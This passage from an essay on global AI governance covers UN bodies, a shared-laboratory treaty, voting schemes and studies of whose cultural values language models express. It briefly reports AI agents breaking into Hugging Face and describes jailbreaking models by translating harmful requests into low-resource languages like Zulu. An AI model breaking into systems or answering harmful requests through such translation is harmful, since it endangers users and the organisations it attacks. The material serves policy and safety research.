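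Wide access to the models would make it harder for the laboratory's owners to dominate everyone else. But MacAskill would give non-members access only as a service, which the project could withdraw as easily as the United States withdrew Fable. Giving those countries copies of the weights would make their access far more secure, but would be far more dangerous if one of them leaked the weights. A reasonable compromise would be to give more governments their own copies of models that are good at defence, such as those that repair software, and to keep the weights of the most dangerous models tightly secured.

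MacAskill would also make the treaty temporary, as Intelsat's first agreements were. Members would have to settle permanent terms within five years of the arrival of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. Intelsat's renegotiation worked because the American lead was expected to shrink, but AGI might make the lead grow. In that case, five years could be far too long, and the United States might have no reason to give anything up. A safer treaty would end the ban on rival projects after a few years unless members voted to renew it, with the first vote due well before AGI. Members who disliked how the laboratory was run could then threaten to build their own.

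None of these safeguards would stop a host determined to break the treaty by force, but together they would make a breach slower and more obvious, giving other states time to respond. They are strong enough for a shared laboratory that still has competitors, but too weak for a permanent world monopoly, where a single failure might be impossible to reverse.

### Adapting a common model

A laboratory's owners also influence the values of its models. In *CERN for AI*, the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, says it wants a European laboratory to make AI "aligned with European values". Under MacAskill's plan, nine rich countries, five of them mainly English-speaking, would have the decisive say over the limits on a model's values. He suggests limits that would stop the model from being loyal to any one country or person, and people in most cultures could accept those limits.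 But the same countries could also use their votes to decide how the model talks about religion, family or children's duties to their parents.

Members of a jointly owned laboratory could each have a model that answers differently. Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text and then train it further to behave in a certain way. The first stage is usually much more expensive, so members could share its cost and carry out some of the second stage themselves. Indonesia could have Indonesian teachers and religious scholars judge the model's answers, and Kenya could do the same in Swahili.

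Giving each member country its own copy of the weights would create a security risk, because the country could remove the safeguards. The laboratory could instead keep the weights and do the extra training needed to adapt the model for each member. It would then test the adapted model for dangerous abilities and leave the member to judge everything else. The treaty would have to specify which limits were fixed, so that a majority of members could not gradually add limits based on their own moral views.

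Later training cannot fully make up for what the first stage left out. If the laboratory used very little Lao text, the model would probably write Lao badly whatever Laos did afterwards, so members would also need a say in the original data.

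## The United Nations panel, dialogue and Bridgetown summit

Under MacAskill's plan, nine countries would make the main decisions about a shared laboratory. The United Nations has 193 member states, almost every country in the world, and its supporters think this gives it a better claim to lead on AI than any smaller group. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI admitted that the UN was "far from perfect" but argued that it had a special legitimacy because it is inclusive and rests on international law, particularly human rights law.

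### The countries left out

The advisory body examined seven AI initiatives from outside the UN to show which countries were missing from them: the OECD and G20 principles of 2019, the drafting of the Council of Europe's AI convention, a declaration by the Global Partnership on AI, a statement by G7 ministers, and the declarations from the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Chesterman noted that only the G7 members were party to all seven. There were 118 countries party to none, a figure he rounds to about a hundred.

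| UN regional group | Member states | Party to none of the seven |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 54 | 48 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 54 | 44 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 25 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 1 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 0 |

The choice of initiatives partly explains the result. Because one of the seven was a G7 statement, no country outside the G7 could have been party to all of them. The count also left out UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions, which were open to nearly every country, and it predates WAICO. A presentation from the UN trade body UNCTAD puts nine of the 118 countries among the top 60 AI nations, so some of them do have an AI industry.

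Their absence seems to have affected what the others discussed. The advisory body found that the major initiatives focused relatively little on some regions' priorities, such as access to computing power, control over training data and the use of AI in armed conflict.

### How the panel and the Dialogue began

The advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue, and UN members agreed to create both in the Global Digital Compact of September 2024. The General Assembly, where each member has one vote, set them up on 26 August 2025. Its *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) contains the rules for both.

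The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General invites applications and recommends a list to the Assembly, taking account of region, gender and countries' levels of development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and candidates must declare conflicts of interest. One co-chair comes from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Every year the panel summarises existing research in a report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can warn governments that safeguards are failing but is not supposed to tell them which laws to pass.

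Regional balance mainly makes the panel more likely to notice problems outside rich countries, and governments there more likely to trust its findings. It can't give every country a representative. The panel has 40 seats, so at least 153 member states have no citizen on it unless someone holds two nationalities, and members are not meant to speak for their governments.

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups. Its co-chairs write a summary. The advisory body had wanted two meetings a year, at which states could voluntarily share information about serious AI incidents. The Assembly approved only one and did not list incident reports among the meeting's subjects. It also excluded military AI from the work of both the panel and the Dialogue, although AI's possible military advantage is a major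 reason for the race between the United States and China.

The resolution passed without a vote. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, said the bloc had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The United States let the resolution through, but at the same meeting it demanded a vote on another text and was the only country to oppose that one.

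The US government had changed its approach by 12 February 2026, when the Assembly met to appoint the 40 panel members, and it asked for a recorded vote. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The other 72 members did not vote. Desmarais (2026) reported that Russia, China and America's European allies voted in favour.

The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She also said the United States would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection of panel members had not been transparent, the Inquirer reported. Guterres replied that two UN agencies and the UN's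 digital office had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations, lists two nominations for the United States, the panel's maximum for any nationality.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, citing the person's management role at a leading state-owned bank. So the United States was not alone in worrying about political influence. But the panel can only summarise research, so it has no authority over American AI, and a biased member would be one of 40. The objection about political influence would be much stronger if the Assembly ever gave the panel power to set rules.

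### The panel's warnings and the Geneva meeting

The panel's co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, released a preliminary report in time for the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. The report presented evidence of human rights violations, growing harm to women and children, and damage to democratic institutions, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Bengio said that science could not currently guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or when used maliciously (Global Issues, *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, 2026). In September, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling". In November it published a brief on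 helping countries to build expertise and test AI in their own languages.

Many of these warnings were already available elsewhere. Bengio had led an earlier international report on AI safety that grew out of the Bletchley summit. The UN panel probably contributes most by giving governments that had no part in that process a common account of the evidence from experts they helped to appoint.

More than 3,000 people and delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, according to *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). Two eight-hour days would have given each delegation less than six minutes to speak, even if nobody else had spoken. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. This can't be literally true, because all UN members had adopted the Global Digital Compact, which deals with AI, two years earlier. He may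 have meant something closer to the advisory body's count of 118. Even so, for many governments this was the first meeting devoted to AI governance where they could question AI companies and richer states.

The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) had urged the organisers to work towards a "Global AI Governance Roadmap", partly to move countries from discussion to action. The Assembly's rules did not require anything so ambitious. Guterres announced several initiatives of his own at the meeting, including a child safety pledge, a network for sharing AI expertise and a global fund.

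### Altman and Amodei at the Security Council

On 23 September, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the UN Security Council. According to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026), they asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. The day before, President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI, so the executives were publicly asking for more than their own government would accept.

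They risked little by asking for common standards, which place few demands on a company until someone decides what they require and what happens to a developer that fails to meet them. Eight days later Altman and Amodei both missed the Australian Senate hearing, where legislators wanted to ask about particular incidents. Tony Oweke, a former digital adviser to Kenya's UN mission, told Stokel-Walker shortly before the briefing that technology companies had called for governments to unite but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. There are some exceptions, such as the people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft who sit on an AI commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July.

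The Security Council was a sensible audience because it can make decisions that bind every UN member. But the United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom can each veto these decisions. The United States and China, which have most of the world's frontier AI, can therefore block the only UN body that might otherwise force them to restrain it.

### What Guterres proposed in Bridgetown

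During the UN General Assembly's main week in September, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). By 20 November, the Call for Control's signatories had grown to 32 states and the European Commission.

Three days later the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where Guterres called for a multilateral AI Risk Management Framework. According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, and help for countries to put these into practice. Guterres asked governments to begin discussions and to develop the framework within a year, backed by independent and credible oversight.

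Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, said before the summit that the framework was "not a treaty" and "not regulation", and described it as something different countries could use to build their own AI safety systems. WAM (2026) reported that Guterres likewise wanted national approaches that work together, with comparable assessments and common terms, rather than one model for everyone. If Kenya and Singapore used the same test, for instance, a Kenyan regulator could rely on a result from Singapore and still set its own limits. This modest design also makes it easier for governments that oppose global regulation to attend. The UN expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts in Bridgetown.

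Independent oversight is harder to reconcile with Gill's description of the framework as neither a treaty nor regulation. Under such a framework, overseers would need companies' consent to examine unreleased models, as Britain's AI Security Institute does.

Gill's strongest evidence was about countries' capacity to respond to attacks. Citing the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026*, he said that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams, while low-income countries had six. The World Bank counts about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them must have none. When OpenAI emailed Australia about the Medicare breach, staff confirmed the flaw within days and took the portal offline. The same email to a government without such a team might have achieved nothing. The UN could reduce this gap by training people, without needing a concession from the United States or China.

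In the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, the summit's hosts urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that participants also proposed regional pools of AI chips to give each country a basic level of computing power. Guterres wants initial pledges of about $3 billion for his global fund, but the Call contains no firm commitments and names no donors, according to Berliner Zeitung. In 2024 the advisory body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year. At that rate, $3 billion would last between three and about eight and a half years.

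### Whether everyone affected should have a say

Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said in Bridgetown that small states often have no chance to comment on rules that affect them. Her complaint appeals to the all-affected principle in political theory, that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. AI developers in the United States and China make decisions that affect people almost everywhere, so if the principle is right, almost everyone should have some say in how governments regulate those developers.

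Taken literally, the principle would give too many people a vote. When the American central bank raises interest rates, Kenya may have to pay more to borrow, but hardly anyone thinks Kenyans should vote on American interest rates. Most important decisions in a large country affect someone abroad, and no country could govern itself if all those people had a vote.

A narrower and more plausible principle is that people could have a claim to a say when a decision exposes them to serious harm that they cannot reasonably avoid. This would cover an AI agent that might attack a foreign bank or hospital, since the victims may never have bought or used the model, but not the price of a chatbot subscription, since customers can choose another product. Under this principle, foreigners have a good claim to help decide how developers contain dangerous agents and report incidents, and a much weaker claim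 over the rest of American or Chinese AI policy.

Friederike Schüür, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London, proposes a similar division for practical reasons. She would let national governments, regional bodies and industry handle whatever they can, and have the UN concentrate on problems that cross borders, such as detecting AI incidents and sharing information about them. This approach follows the principle of subsidiarity and partly addresses the fear that a UN role would reduce local choice.

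"A say" can mean a chance to speak, a vote or a veto. The Dialogue gives countries a chance to speak, which helps when powerful governments don't know what is going wrong elsewhere. The advisory body argued that including countries with different views helps everyone anticipate threats. But in the earlier example, the host state refused to spend 10 on a safeguard because it bore only 5 of the harm. Barbados could not change that decision with a speech, because the host state would still bear only 5. Barbados would need a vote that counted or something to bargain with.

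Governments also do not always speak for the people affected. Uyghurs have no UN delegation apart from China's. Civil society groups can attend the Dialogue, which gives minorities another way to be heard, but the Assembly left help with travel costs to voluntary donations.

### Counting states or counting people

The General Assembly's rule of one vote per member protects small states, but it gives their citizens far more voting weight than those of large states. India has about 5,000 times as many people as Barbados, and each country has one vote. The 97 least populous members, a bare majority, together have roughly 280 million people, or under 4% of the world's population.

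Votes in proportion to population would treat individuals more equally, at least formally. But India and China would have about 35% of the votes between them, and the seven most populous countries would have a majority. Barbados would have less than 0.004%, and so almost no influence. China's government would also cast 17% of the world's votes without having faced a competitive national election.

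In 1946 the British scientist Lionel Penrose proposed a compromise in which a country's votes in a world assembly would rise with the square root of its population. India would have about 72 times as many votes as Barbados. Penrose chose the square root because a person's chance of casting the deciding vote in a close national election falls with the square root of the number of voters. In a country with four times as many voters, each person is about half as likely to cast that vote. But the calculation assumes that each government votes as most of its citizens would, so it does not work for a one-party state.

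Another option is to require two majorities, one of states and one of the world's population. This would prevent many small countries, or a few very populous ones, from imposing a rule on everyone else. However, neither count reflects where AI technology is located. The table combines both counts with the Epoch AI estimate of computing power cited earlier.

| | Votes if states count equally | Votes by population | Share of AI computing power |
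|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.5% | 4% | about 75% |
| China | 0.5% | 17% | about 15% |
| All other UN members | 99% | 79% | about 10% |

The choice between the two systems matters a lot to India and Barbados, but the United States has reason to reject both because other countries could easily outvote it under either. Allocating votes by computing power might satisfy the United States, but it would also remove the reason for turning to the UN.

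### Whether a broad majority can bind the powerful

General Assembly resolutions on matters like AI are recommendations, and a treaty binds only the states that join it. In 2017, 122 countries adopted a treaty banning nuclear weapons, but none of the nine countries that have them has joined. A strict AI treaty could likewise win overwhelming support among UN members but have little effect on the countries that build frontier models.

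Powerful states sometimes follow rules they have not formally accepted. The United States never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but it treats the convention's main rules on navigation as binding custom because its navy benefits from them. AI incident reporting might work similarly, since American companies and agencies would want to hear about attacks that began in China. A limit on the most capable models is much less likely to gain acceptance this way, because the leading country would have to give something up.

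The UN can reach companies only through its member states, but those states are also customers. If they set joint conditions for market access, as Macron proposed, they would need a common safety assessment, and Gill's framework could supply one without being a treaty. A developer could then pass the assessment once and sell in every participating country, which would be cheaper than meeting each country's own rules. Conditions of sale alone would not cover unreleased models.

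Sceptics think this takes too long. Oweke, who helped secure the creation of both UN bodies, does not expect them to change much in the short run, and calls persuading the US government to trust the UN "an extremely uphill task". Tech Policy Press warned in *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue But Questions Linger* that ambitious international agreements have often failed for lack of accountability and enforcement. Like Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, Aguirre wants governments to act now. He would have each country license developers, hold executives criminally liable for serious harm and exclude unsafe companies from its market, though Barbados would again struggle to do this alone.

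The UN's defenders mostly make limited claims for it. Nighat Dad, a Pakistani digital rights lawyer, accepts that the power to slow AI development lies with a few companies and their host governments. She thinks the UN can make sure that the rest of the world is more than a place for them to compete. Oweke also points out that the United States proposed the Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China followed with another. Both governments evidently valued the other members' approval, although neither had to accept a limit on its own models to get it.

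### The search for a new Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026, and the Security Council has not agreed on a successor. A candidate needs at least nine of its 15 votes and no veto. In the tenth straw poll, on 30 November, Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica had 11 votes in favour but four against, including two from permanent members, according to Business Standard's *UN still hasn't agreed on next secretary-general as Dec 31 deadline nears*. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight in favour and one permanent member against her. Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA, had three permanent members against him. Diplomats have discussed appointing a caretaker.

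The panel could continue under a caretaker, since its members' terms run until February 2029, and the next Dialogue is due in New York in 2027. The risk framework is more vulnerable because it is still a proposal and Guterres has been its main advocate. He has said he will advise his successor to pay particular attention to control of AI, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*.

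The new Secretary-General may also have less money and a narrower mandate. In January Trump told federal agencies to stop taking part in or funding 31 UN bodies, as far as the law allowed. On 19 November the United States, Russia and China jointly promised to reform the UN and stressed its basic task of keeping international peace and security (VietNamNet's *Liên Hợp Quốc lên phương án ứng phó nguy cơ khuyết ghế*). The American delegate had made a similar argument against the AI panel in February. The General Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue, and whether to strengthen their powers, when it reviews the Global Digital Compact in the session beginning in September 2027.

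## Tests of whose values AI models express

Companies in a few countries make the AI models that people everywhere ask about divorce, religion and obedience to parents, and a UN vote has no direct effect on the answers. Researchers have tried to measure whose values those answers express. "Values" here means a pattern in the answers, since a model can favour one view without believing anything. Most tests find a slant towards Western opinion, even in Chinese models, but its size depends heavily on how researchers ask the questions.

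### How values get into a model

Some of a model's values come from its original training text. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that about half of the text on the internet is in English. A model therefore learns far more from what English speakers have written about marriage or God than from what Lao speakers have.

In later training, human raters compare the model's answers, and the developer teaches it to produce the kind they prefer. This can make the model favor the majority's opinion more heavily than the raters do as a group. Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer that calls divorce acceptable and 30% prefer one that condemns it. If the training rewards the more popular answer, the model may learn to give it almost every time.

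Companies also write rules for how a model should behave and train it to follow them. People disagree about what harm is, so even a rule against causing harm can favour some people's values over others'. For example, a model that treats smacking a child as harmful conflicts with the values of parents who consider it good discipline.

Governments add their own limits, such as China's rule on "core socialist values". In July 2025 President Trump told US federal agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standard of ideological neutrality. This gives companies that want government contracts a reason to adjust their products.

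Most companies keep their training data secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how much each of these influences matters and can only test the finished model.

### Measuring the distance between a model and a country

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) gave an Anthropic model 2,556 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. They compared the probability the model assigned to each option with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option.

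One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model chose the economy with a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. Durmus and colleagues measured such gaps with the Jensen-Shannon distance. With logarithms to base 2, it runs from 0, when two sets of answers match exactly, to 1, when they do not overlap. The calculation below assumes that everyone who did not choose the economy chose democracy.

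To compare the model with the United States, we first average their answers. This gives 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for democracy. We then work out how far each of the two is from that average, by multiplying each share by the logarithm of its ratio to the average share and adding up the results:

- Model: 0.0135 × log₂(0.0135 / 0.213) + 0.9865 × log₂(0.9865 / 0.787) ≈ 0.267
- United States: 0.412 × log₂(0.412 / 0.213) + 0.588 × log₂(0.588 / 0.787) ≈ 0.145

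The mean of these two numbers is 0.206, and the distance is its square root, about 0.45. The table gives the results for three countries.

| Country | Chose a strong economy | Distance from the model |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 41.2% | 0.45 |
| Turkey | 48.7% | 0.51 |
| Russia | 83.1% | 0.78 |

By the same formula, Americans and Russians are only 0.37 apart. The model is closer to Americans than to Russians on this question, but further from Americans than Russians are. Calling its answer American would be misleading, because the answer falls almost entirely on one side of a question that divides Americans.

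Durmus and colleagues found that, averaged over all the questions, the model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Most of its training text was in English, and most of its raters were North Americans. Anthropic had also trained it on a few principles meant to encourage other perspectives, but these evidently did not cancel out the effects of the rest of its training.

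Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages. Asking how someone from Russia would respond changed the answers more, but partly by producing a stereotype. About 31% of Russians surveyed said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when it answered as a Russian.

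Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, used ten questions from the World Values Survey and its European counterpart to place five OpenAI models on a map of world cultures. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression. The models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Telling the newer models to answer as an average person from a given country brought them closer to that country's real answers in 71–81% of cases, but in the rest it made no improvement or moved them further away.

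### Ratings from real conversations

Few people ask chatbots survey questions. For the PRISM study, published in 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues instead had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, talk to 21 models and score the replies. The participants also described their backgrounds and what they wanted from AI, so the researchers could link these details to each of about 8,000 conversations.

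In PRISM, people from different backgrounds tended to raise different subjects and to rank the models differently. Kirk and colleagues then simulated a developer that picks a model by consulting only some of the participants, and found that the choice of participants affected how well the model suited everyone else. The simulation is better evidence than a survey would be that the choice of raters matters. But nearly all the conversations were in English, so PRISM provides little evidence about what Lao or Swahili speakers think of the answers they get in their own languages.

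### American, Chinese and European models

Haslett and colleagues tested whether models take on the values of the country where their developers work, in which case Chinese models should answer like Chinese people. They gave ten Chinese and ten American models a questionnaire on moral attitudes such as care, loyalty and respect for authority, and 19 questions from the World Values Survey about whether actions such as divorce or euthanasia can be justified. They asked each model every question 20 times and compared its average answers with those of about 1,000 people for the first questionnaire and 5,000 for the second.

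Haslett and colleagues tested 20 models, and all of them answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Chinese respondents averaged 0.30 lower than their similarity to Americans, on a scale from −1 to 1. The gap was only about 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Both figures exclude five models that refused to answer some questions, such as whether abortion is justifiable. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese national, reduced the slant only slightly.

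Much of the difference comes from a few subjects. The models and the American respondents rated homosexuality and casual sex as more justifiable than the Chinese respondents did, and corporal punishment and false benefit claims as less justifiable. Chinese models rated homosexuality as, if anything, slightly more justifiable than American models did.

Haslett and colleagues can only speculate about the causes. Chinese developers also train their models on large amounts of English text, and OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of training on answers from OpenAI's models, which could give DeepSeek's models the same slant. Developers in both countries also train models to be harmless. On the moral questionnaire, Americans gave their highest ratings to statements about protecting others from harm, while Chinese respondents gave those statements only average ratings.

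This doesn't show that China's content rules have no effect. The World Values Survey lacks Chinese answers to some questions about security and political systems, and Haslett and colleagues did not test those subjects. Other researchers have found clearer differences on political subjects. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The American government is not a neutral judge of Chinese AI, but a group led by Maarten Buyl at Ghent University also found that models from different regions gave different moral assessments of political figures. A Chinese model may therefore be fairly liberal about divorce and still avoid criticising the Communist Party.

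We know less about European models. Haslett and colleagues discuss a 2025 study by Simon Münker that included models from France, the United States and China, but he compared them with people in the United States and South Korea, so we can't tell from it whether French models answer like French people. A European laboratory that promises "European values" would need a comparison with people in Europe to support the claim.

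### Asking a model to speak for a country

A user in Kenya could tell a model where they live, hoping it will adapt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) tested this and other ways of adapting four more recent models, one of them Chinese. It used 101 questions from the World Values Survey and 13 combinations of country and language.

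The baseline was each model's answers in English with no country mentioned. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average distance from the survey results was between 0.31 and 0.37. The table shows how much closer each change brought the answers to the survey results. Negative numbers mean the answers moved further away.

| Model | Ask in the local language | "I am from Kenya" | "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | "How would someone from Kenya answer?" |
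|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3 (Chinese) | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Using the local language alone made three of the four models slightly worse. Asking models to predict how people in a country would answer worked best, but it closed only about a fifth of the gap for GPT-5.4. It also changes the task, since a model that predicts how Kenyans would answer a question about marriage may still advise a Kenyan user as it would an American.

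Some of the gap is unavoidable because each model gave only one answer per question. If a country divides evenly between yes and no, either answer is 0.5 away from it. A model could therefore score badly without any cultural slant.

The models did best on religion, where countries differ in well-known ways, and worst on trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 overestimated how much Indians trust their institutions and missed the unusually high trust that Chinese respondents report. Its accuracy improved little when it was asked about the United Kingdom, Canada or the United States, probably because responses from those countries differ only subtly from its usual answers. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) describes a different failure, in which models portrayed all countries as rather similar and close to the middle of the scale. A model can therefore exaggerate a national difference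 on one subject and understate it on another.

Locally built models did not do much better. Wedgwood and colleagues tested Jais for Arabic, Airavata for Hindi and a small model from the Russian company Yandex. When asked for predictions, none improved as much as GPT-5.4 or Gemini, and Jais's answers moved slightly away from Arab opinion. But local models are much smaller than the leading general ones. The scores also measure improvement over a model's own English answers, so a model that already answered like local people would have less room to improve. These results don't show that local models are pointless, but a government can't assume that a model will express its people's values just because a local company built it.

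### Weaker safeguards in some languages

Language also affects how safe a model is. The UN innovation network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the scientific panel's November brief, reports large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages. It adds that people can get round safety protections more easily in some low-resource languages, which have little digital text to train on. Panel member Vukosi Marivate named African languages and Caribbean creoles among those where models perform worse and may be less safe, according to UA.News' *UN Secretary-General Guterres calls for discussing global AI safety rules*.

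In 2023, researchers at Brown University translated harmful requests into several low-resource languages, including Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4 would answer 79% of them in at least one of these languages. In English it answered fewer than 1%. Developers have since improved their safeguards, but the panel's findings suggest that they have not closed the gap.

Weak safeguards in Zulu endanger English speakers too, because anyone can use a translation tool. Suppose a model blocks 99% of harmful requests in English and 80% in Zulu. If someone makes ten independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 10% in English and 89% in Zulu. The host state would therefore protect its own people by requiring better safeguards in languages that few of them speak.

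In 2025 the network of national AI institutes tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Malay, Swahili and Telugu. The tests used more than 6,000 translated prompts on topics such as privacy, crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. An AI system graded the answers, but its reliability also varied, so the institutes had people check the answers too. A government that relied on automatic grading alone might wrongly conclude that a model was safe in its own language.

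Speakers of these languages often pay more for this poorer service. Schlaepfer (2026) explains in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* that companies usually charge by the token, a short piece of text, and that models split many low-resource languages into more tokens than English. If a question needs three times as many tokens in Telugu, it costs three times as much to ask.

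### How reliable the tests are

Some apparent differences between cultures may come from the test itself. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave 180 survey questions to five models, including Mistral Large, a French model, and changed only the presentation. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its wording.

Khan and colleagues compared the effect of changes in presentation with differences between people in 15 countries. On a scale from 0 to 1, the countries' answers had a standard deviation of 0.114, about a third of the step from "agree" to "disagree" on a four-point scale. The changes in presentation often shifted a model's answers by more than that. An evaluator could therefore change which country a model seems to resemble by listing the same options in reverse. They also found that a model's agreement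 with a culture on some issues did not reliably predict agreement on others.

The answers offered to a model can affect the results as much as their order. Earlier researchers had made models choose between pairs such as saving ten people in the United States or ten in Nigeria, and had reported that the models valued lives in some countries more than in others. Their main findings did not hold up when Khan and colleagues let a model say it was indifferent.

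This criticism most weakens precise claims, such as a ranking of countries by their similarity to one model. It weakens Haslett and colleagues' main result less, because a quirk of presentation could explain that result only if it pushed 20 models from many companies in the same direction on two different questionnaires. That is possible, since asking the same question 20 times does not correct for the order of the options. Researchers could easily find out by repeating the study with the options reversed.

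National averages are also a poor guide to what people in a country think. On the moral questionnaire, the average Chinese answers were slightly closer to individual Americans' answers than to individual Chinese people's. Chinese respondents evidently disagreed widely with each other, so a model could match their average while resembling few of them.

Survey answers also don't necessarily predict what a model does in use. If a student asks whether to take a job abroad or stay near her ageing parents, we can infer little from a model's "loyalty" score about whether it would treat the parents as an obligation, an obstacle or one consideration among several. Khan and colleagues tried a more realistic task, asking models to choose between job applications rewritten to suggest different cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The models' preferences again depended on how the researchers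 presented the choice.

### What oversight could change

An international body might not stop AI from spreading one country's values, which supporters of global governance sometimes hope it would do. If a model's slant toward those values comes mostly from training text, raters and company rules, it will remain when a different authority inspects the model. Even a jointly owned laboratory would probably produce similar answers if it used the same web pages and hired the same sort of raters.

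National control does not remove the slant either. The Chinese government has far more power over its developers than a UN agency is likely to have, yet their models still answer more like Americans about sex and punishment. China may not have tried hard to change this, since its content rules focus on threats to the state. But a government that did try would have to pay for better data and more varied raters, because a law alone would not provide them.

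An international body could pay for text and speech collections in languages that companies neglect, and for native speakers to write tests. The UN panel recommends such tests as a way for countries to see how models perform locally. Regulators at any level could also require companies to disclose where their raters live and which languages the raters work in. These disclosures would give the public some evidence about the causes of a model's slant, when at present it can observe only the results.

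Someone would still have to decide what a model should aim for. Durmus et al. and Wedgwood et al. measured how closely models match national opinion, but did not claim that models should match it. A model that repeated the majority view of homosexuality in China would fit the national average better but treat gay Chinese users worse. On contested moral questions, a model that could accurately describe the main views in a country, including those of minorities, might serve people there better than one that adopted the most common view.

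Governments can agree on safety tests without settling that question. Brazil and Indonesia may want AI models to give different answers about religion, but both have reason to demand that safeguards against fraud or bomb-making work as well in Portuguese and Indonesian as in English.

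## Shared rules that leave room for cultural difference

In November 2021, Brazil, Indonesia and every other member of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted a shared set of rules for AI called the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence. It has probably had the formal support of more governments than any other detailed text on AI, in part because it is voluntary.

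### How UNESCO's members reached agreement

UNESCO's members asked in November 2019 for the text that became the *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). A group of 24 experts wrote a draft, consulted the public and revised it in the summer of 2020. The revised draft then went to governments for written comments, with a note that it did not necessarily represent their views.

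Experts chosen by governments negotiated the final wording over ten days in April and June 2021. UNESCO's *Final Report of the Rapporteur* (2021) counts about 300 participants, from 102 member states and 49 observers. Nearly half of UNESCO's member states therefore had no one at the talks.

According to UNESCO, all 193 members adopted the result by acclamation, meaning without a counted vote. Some governments may have agreed with all of it, while others may have seen no point in opposing a nonbinding text. The United States took part only as an observer because it had left UNESCO. It rejoined in 2023, then announced in 2025 that it would leave again at the end of December 2026.

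### What the Recommendation asks for

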